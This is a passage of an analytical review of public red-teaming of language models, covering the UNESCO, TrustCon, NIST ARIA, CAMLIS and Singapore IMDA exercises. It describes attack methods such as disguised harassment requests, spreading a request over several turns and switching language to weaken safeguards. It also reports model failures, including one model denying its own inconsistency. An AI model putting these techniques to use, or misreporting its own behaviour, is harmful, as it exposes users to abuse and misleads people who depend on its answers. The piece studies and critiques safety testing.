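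To test for deliberate harm, a tester poses as someone who wants to harass a woman journalist and disguises the purpose of the request. In the published example, the model complied and produced abuse in more than one language. A harasser could post it from fake accounts to make it look as if many people in different countries were attacking her. This danger is familiar to anyone who has worked in trust and safety, but AI makes it faster and removes the need to write the insults or know the languages. In an earlier UNESCO survey of 901 women journalists in 125 countries, 73% said they had experienced online violence.

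Much of the guide is about how to organise a test. Chowdhury and colleagues tell organisers to choose a narrow question and agree beforehand what counts as a failure. Developers may help but must not control the test. Organisers should have about one helper for every 20 participants and offer mental health support if the material is distressing. Afterwards, reviewers should discard results that testers flagged by mistake, and organisers should report the rest to the model's owner and check six months or a year later whether the owner has changed anything.

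Outsiders cannot easily follow up UNESCO's own exercise in that way, because Humane Intelligence kept the model's identity secret and the guide gives no failure rates from the diplomats' session. Readers can copy the method but cannot find out whether the model's developer fixed what the diplomats found.

### The TrustCon workshop

In summer 2025, Humane Intelligence and Columbia University's Technology & Democracy Initiative ran a workshop at TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety professionals. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes how participants tested several language models in two roles, a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor called "Ask the Historian". The participants included company staff, campaigners, academics and regulators. They received instructions and sample requests, considered what could go wrong, and then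 made up their own scenarios. They also practised turning the results into advice for lawyers, product teams and executives.

A participant falsely told the history tutor that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the model repeated this as fact in later replies. The error is trivial, but the tutor could also confirm a student's more serious misunderstanding instead of correcting it.

In the therapist role, the models refused openly dangerous requests but missed danger that depended on context. One participant played a person with depression and asked for ordinary local information that someone at risk could use for self-harm, and the chatbot supplied it. Another model produced a diet plan that might encourage an eating disorder. Participants posing as lonely adults asked about befriending children, and some of the advice they received could have helped a person groom a child.

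A filter that checks one message at a time will often miss such cases, because the warning sign and the request may come in different messages. Platform moderators know the problem from harassment, where each post can look harmless until someone reads the whole exchange. A chatbot, however, processes the earlier messages along with the latest one, so developers can train it to take them into account.

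When participants also switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate limits in English gave explicit, unsolicited advice about infidelity. When a participant pointed out the inconsistency, the model denied it. Weedon and colleagues suggest that safety measures may be weaker in some languages. The result fits that explanation, but a few improvised conversations are not enough to separate the effect of language from differences in wording or from chance.

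The workshop was a small training exercise, and its results are anecdotal. Weedon and colleagues do not name the models or say how many people took part, how many conversations they held or how often each failure occurred. The participants were also trying to make the models fail. The examples show that these failures were possible in mid-2025, but not how often an ordinary student or patient would have encountered them. Developers have released many newer models since. The paper's claim that AI tools "simply cannot grasp nuance" goes beyond this evidence.

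Weedon and colleagues are more convincing on what happens after a test. They advise red teamers to connect their findings to a company's priorities and legal duties so that managers will act. But some of the harms that participants found did not clearly fit among the risks a company tracks, and Weedon and colleagues thought these harms were just as important. Skeadas had met the same obstacle in social media. She told the Gender Security Project that trust and safety staff can push for change, but that they work in businesses where the engineers who build the product have more influence.

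## Public tests of AI models at Humane Intelligence

Humane Intelligence has also worked with government agencies on tests much larger than the TrustCon workshop. Four took place in late 2024, three in the United States and one across Asia. Skeadas has discussed them as a staff member and co-wrote a paper on three of them. Published accounts seldom identify her tasks, so credit for the results belongs to the teams.

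### How a test works

Skeadas described the process to Inclusion Geeks. Staff and a partner organisation choose one or more models and decide what to look for, most often factual errors, bias or weak cybersecurity. They write scenarios, such as planning a trip, that are likely to bring out those problems. Testers then talk to the model and flag replies that seem to break the rules. Annotators check the flagged exchanges and confirm the "successful exploits", in which a tester did obtain a forbidden output. Staff analyse the confirmed cases to find where the model is weak and what needs fixing.

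Annotators can throw out false alarms, but they never see failures that testers don't flag, such as a wrong answer that a tester believes. Skeadas therefore prefers experts for narrow technical subjects. She says members of the public are better at covering a wide range of harms, and that they learn how AI testing works by taking part.

Skeadas also distinguishes adversarial testers, who try to make the model fail, from testers who behave like normal users, such as pupils using a school chatbot. Adversarial testers usually find more failures, but the problems the other testers find may be more realistic. She thinks the two approaches complement each other.

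### The military medical test

As an example of expert testing, she cites an exercise for the US Defense Department, since renamed the Department of War. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots. They recorded over 800 possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

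The volunteer testers used fictional cases instead of patients' records. The department hid the models' names from them to prevent bias, and later declined to give the names to a reporter. A spokesperson said some of the biases related to demographics but would not go into detail, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

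Without the number of exchanges or the severity of the errors, outsiders can't tell whether the 800 findings mean that the models were dangerous or that 200 careful people each noted about four minor problems. The department can do more with the results. It planned to turn them into benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for judging products that companies offer it.

### The NIST pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which Skeadas co-wrote, reports that 457 people enrolled to test three language models in September and October 2024. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted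 seven applications to the pilot as a whole. The counts may differ because an application is a product built on a model, and several applications can share one model.

The three scenarios were deliberately harmless. Applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a user's allergies and preferences, or give accurate travel advice. NIST (2025) explains what each task stood for:

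- Plot spoilers stood for private or dangerous information that a model should withhold.
- Meals with forbidden ingredients stood for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- Invented landmarks and impossible routes stood for false statements made with confidence.

An application could also fail by being too cautious, for instance by refusing to name an actor's other shows.

These substitutes let ordinary people take part without handling disturbing material. However, developers put far more effort into stopping a model from giving weapons advice than into stopping it from revealing who dies in the last episode. A model that reveals the ending might therefore still refuse to give weapons advice.

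NIST also had ordinary users try the applications and ran short lists of fixed prompts. It published example risk scores from 0 to 10 for one application in each scenario, and a higher score means more risk. On the question of whether a guardrail had failed, the scores were:

| Application | Red teamers | Ordinary users | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.00 |
| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 | 5.00 |
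| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 | 5.33 |

NIST warns against comparing applications, but the scores within each row fit Skeadas's view that adversarial testers expose more failures than ordinary users. For the meal planner, though, eight fixed prompts produced a higher score than the red teamers did.

Even with such simple tasks, annotators often struggled to decide whether a guardrail had failed. In the larger of two sets of judgments, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. NIST has continued with the approach and published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

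### The unpublished CAMLIS report

In October 2024, some of the pilot's 30 highest scorers tested products from four developers at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Humane Intelligence organised the exercise with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. The testers worked in two teams and also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming.

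WIRED reported on the exercise in August 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises the findings and identifies the government programme as ARIA. The targets were Meta's Llama model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups in several languages other than English, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

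The team's report never came out. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication*, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies was already very difficult under President Biden, so the change of government may be only part of the explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

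Company representatives attended the exercise and could take the findings back to their engineers, but customers and other researchers had to rely on press reports. In their own paper a year after the event, Kennedy and colleagues describe how the exercise worked but do not say how many failures the testers found.

The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for similar testing, according to The Decoder. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since worked with the company Gray Swan on a large competition to attack AI agents, which CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

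### Singapore's test of cultural bias

Humane Intelligence partnered in Singapore with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator. On 5 November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested four models for stereotypes in English and in the languages of nine Asian countries. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore. Another 308 people took part online in December, according to IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025).

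The experts first met in online workshops to choose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. Those from India added caste, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. IMDA then wrote a guide to what counted as harmful, and annotators who knew both English and the regional language applied it. In some of the confirmed failures, models described people from Shanghai as cunning or suggested that members of lower castes in India should do manual work.

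The half-day session in November produced 1,335 successful exploits. According to IMDA, testers obtained 86.1% of them in a single turn (one request and one reply). IMDA had told testers to act as ordinary, well-meaning users, and concluded that cultural bias is "not uncommon in everyday use". But unlike ordinary users, testers earned points for making a model say something prejudiced. The 86.1% also partly reflects the scoring, which favoured short exchanges because IMDA wanted single requests it could reuse in benchmarks.

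Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful exploits and English for 30.6%. These are shares of all successful exploits, not the rates at which models failed in each language. For example, if testers sent a model 200 requests in Thai and 50 in English, and got 20 biased replies in Thai and 10 in English, Thai would account for 20 of the 30 failures, or 67%. But the failure rate would be higher in English, at 20% (10 of 50), than in Thai, at 10% (20 of 200).

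Comparing the languages requires the number of attempts in each. If about 69% of all requests were in regional languages, the Singapore result would show no difference. IMDA treats the figure as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result and calls its findings "indicative signals". In some countries, testers found it easier to get harmful replies in English.

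All these results are for 2024 models. In January 2026 IMDA held a second challenge, this time with the company Terra Systems. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated AI applications leak secret information. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt, which do allow a comparison between English and regional languages. Three of the four types of attack worked more often in regional languages. The largest gap was 52.54% in regional languages against 21.59% in English, and the smallest was about one percentage point. The fourth type, which relied on social conventions, worked less often in regional languages (26.26%) than in English (37.56%).

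The 2026 figures are better evidence that protection can be weaker outside English, but they can't confirm the 2024 result, because leaking a password is a different failure from repeating a stereotype and the underlying models were different. Testers also faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so what they learned in one could have helped them in the other.

### Cultural misalignment

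Skeadas connects the Singapore test with what she calls cultural misalignment, meaning that models fit some cultures' values better than others'. In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a model departs from what people in general want. She told Inclusion Geeks that models learn mostly from Western material. They also handle humour, sarcasm and nuance less well in languages with little text online, even if many people speak them.

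Better language skills would not solve the whole problem, since a model can write perfect Hindi and still repeat a prejudice about caste. It is also hard to make a model reflect a culture's values without repeating its stereotypes. In the Singapore test, a model's response suggested that women in Japan should look after harmony at work while men concentrated on business growth. Some people in Japan may well agree, while others would find it insulting. IMDA addressed this by having local experts help set the threshold for harm. This is better than leaving the decision to a developer in California, but a few academics can't determine what a whole country values.

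Models sometimes did better than the testers expected. One gave an accurate, detailed description of the funeral customs of an indigenous group in Sulawesi, Indonesia. Skeadas's example of Navajo and Greek American mourning calls for the same kind of knowledge. Overall, though, IMDA found "more misses than hits".

### The case for public red teaming

Kennedy and 12 co-authors, including Skeadas, argue that nobody takes full responsibility for testing AI. Most people who can do expert testing at scale work for the large AI companies. Smaller firms that build products on those companies' models may simply trust that the models are safe, and public bodies have rarely seen testing as their job. The group proposes that governments organise tests, residents carry them out and smaller developers submit their products.

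This is their answer to two criticisms of existing practice. One is that a company's own testers may know too much about the system, rely on the company's definitions of harm and be too similar to one another. The other is that general lists of harms don't fit local circumstances. The Singapore workshops are good evidence for the second, because they produced categories, such as caste, that a team elsewhere could easily have left out.

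There is less evidence that the public finds what a company's team misses. Organisers would have to give both groups the same system and compare the results to show that, and Kennedy and colleagues report no such comparison. They also claim that a public exercise can draw on the diversity of a whole country. Open enrolment helps, but 457 volunteers are not a cross-section of the United States, and the organisers sent invitations specifically to AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers. Most of the authors' evidence comes from exercises that they or their colleagues helped to run.

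Skeadas also co-wrote *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a 20-author paper that makes a broader argument about testing. *Reality Check* distinguishes a system's immediate output from its "second-order effects", the longer-term consequences of using it. A benchmark can measure how often a homework chatbot gives the right answer, but not whether pupils who use the chatbot for a year can still solve the problems alone.

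Schwartz and colleagues list other weaknesses of benchmarks. Many consist of single questions in English, and developers can tune a model to score well on them. Some test questions also end up in the training data, so the model has already seen them. They would start by asking the people affected by a system what matters to them. They would then use red teaming to find out what can go wrong, and field testing, in which people use the system normally, to find out how often it does.

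The NIST pilot combined red teaming and field testing in this way, but it did not measure second-order effects. NIST asked users of the meal planner how likely they were to cook the recommended dish, which measured only their intentions a few minutes after a chat.

### What critics say

An early critique, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), reviewed the research literature and six exercises, most of them by AI companies. The aims were often vague. Testers with little time kept returning to failures that were easy to produce, and harder ones may have gone untested. The organisers published examples of the failures in only half the cases. The paper argued that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". It listed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test.

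Kennedy and colleagues cite this critique and agree that red teaming is "not a silver bullet". The Singapore challenge partly solved the problem of easy failures by giving testers points for original requests and for covering several kinds of bias. But it also gave them points for producing many failures quickly, which encouraged them to look for easy ones.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They ask whose interests such events serve and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They want people to have a say in more than the testing of finished systems.

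Humane Intelligence's partners in Singapore let local experts define the harms, which gave those experts more influence than testers normally have. But all four exercises tested models that companies had already built. A clinician could report that a medical chatbot was biased, but the test did not cover whether the military should have one. Twitter's advisory council was weak, but it saw some products while they were still drafts.

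A more recent objection concerns the instructions that testers receive. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues wrote 45 versions of real instructions and gave them to an AI model that played the tester. It attacked five models, including itself, and produced 20,812 usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. The type of harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as which model was attacked.

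People may respond to instructions differently from a simulated tester, and a single AI model judged all the results. The examples and definitions also came with the original instructions, so other differences between the texts could explain part of the effect. Still, the study supports the view that the organisers of any public test largely decide in advance what testers will find. For example, hundreds of people looking for plot spoilers will reveal little about medical advice. NIST partly allowed for this by asking its red teamers whether they had seen harmful output outside the scenario.

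Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were told to do. NIST published its full instructions, along with the fixed prompts and questionnaires, so other researchers can criticise or repeat the pilot. The Defense Department has only outlined its instructions, and the CAMLIS team has not published its own account of its test.
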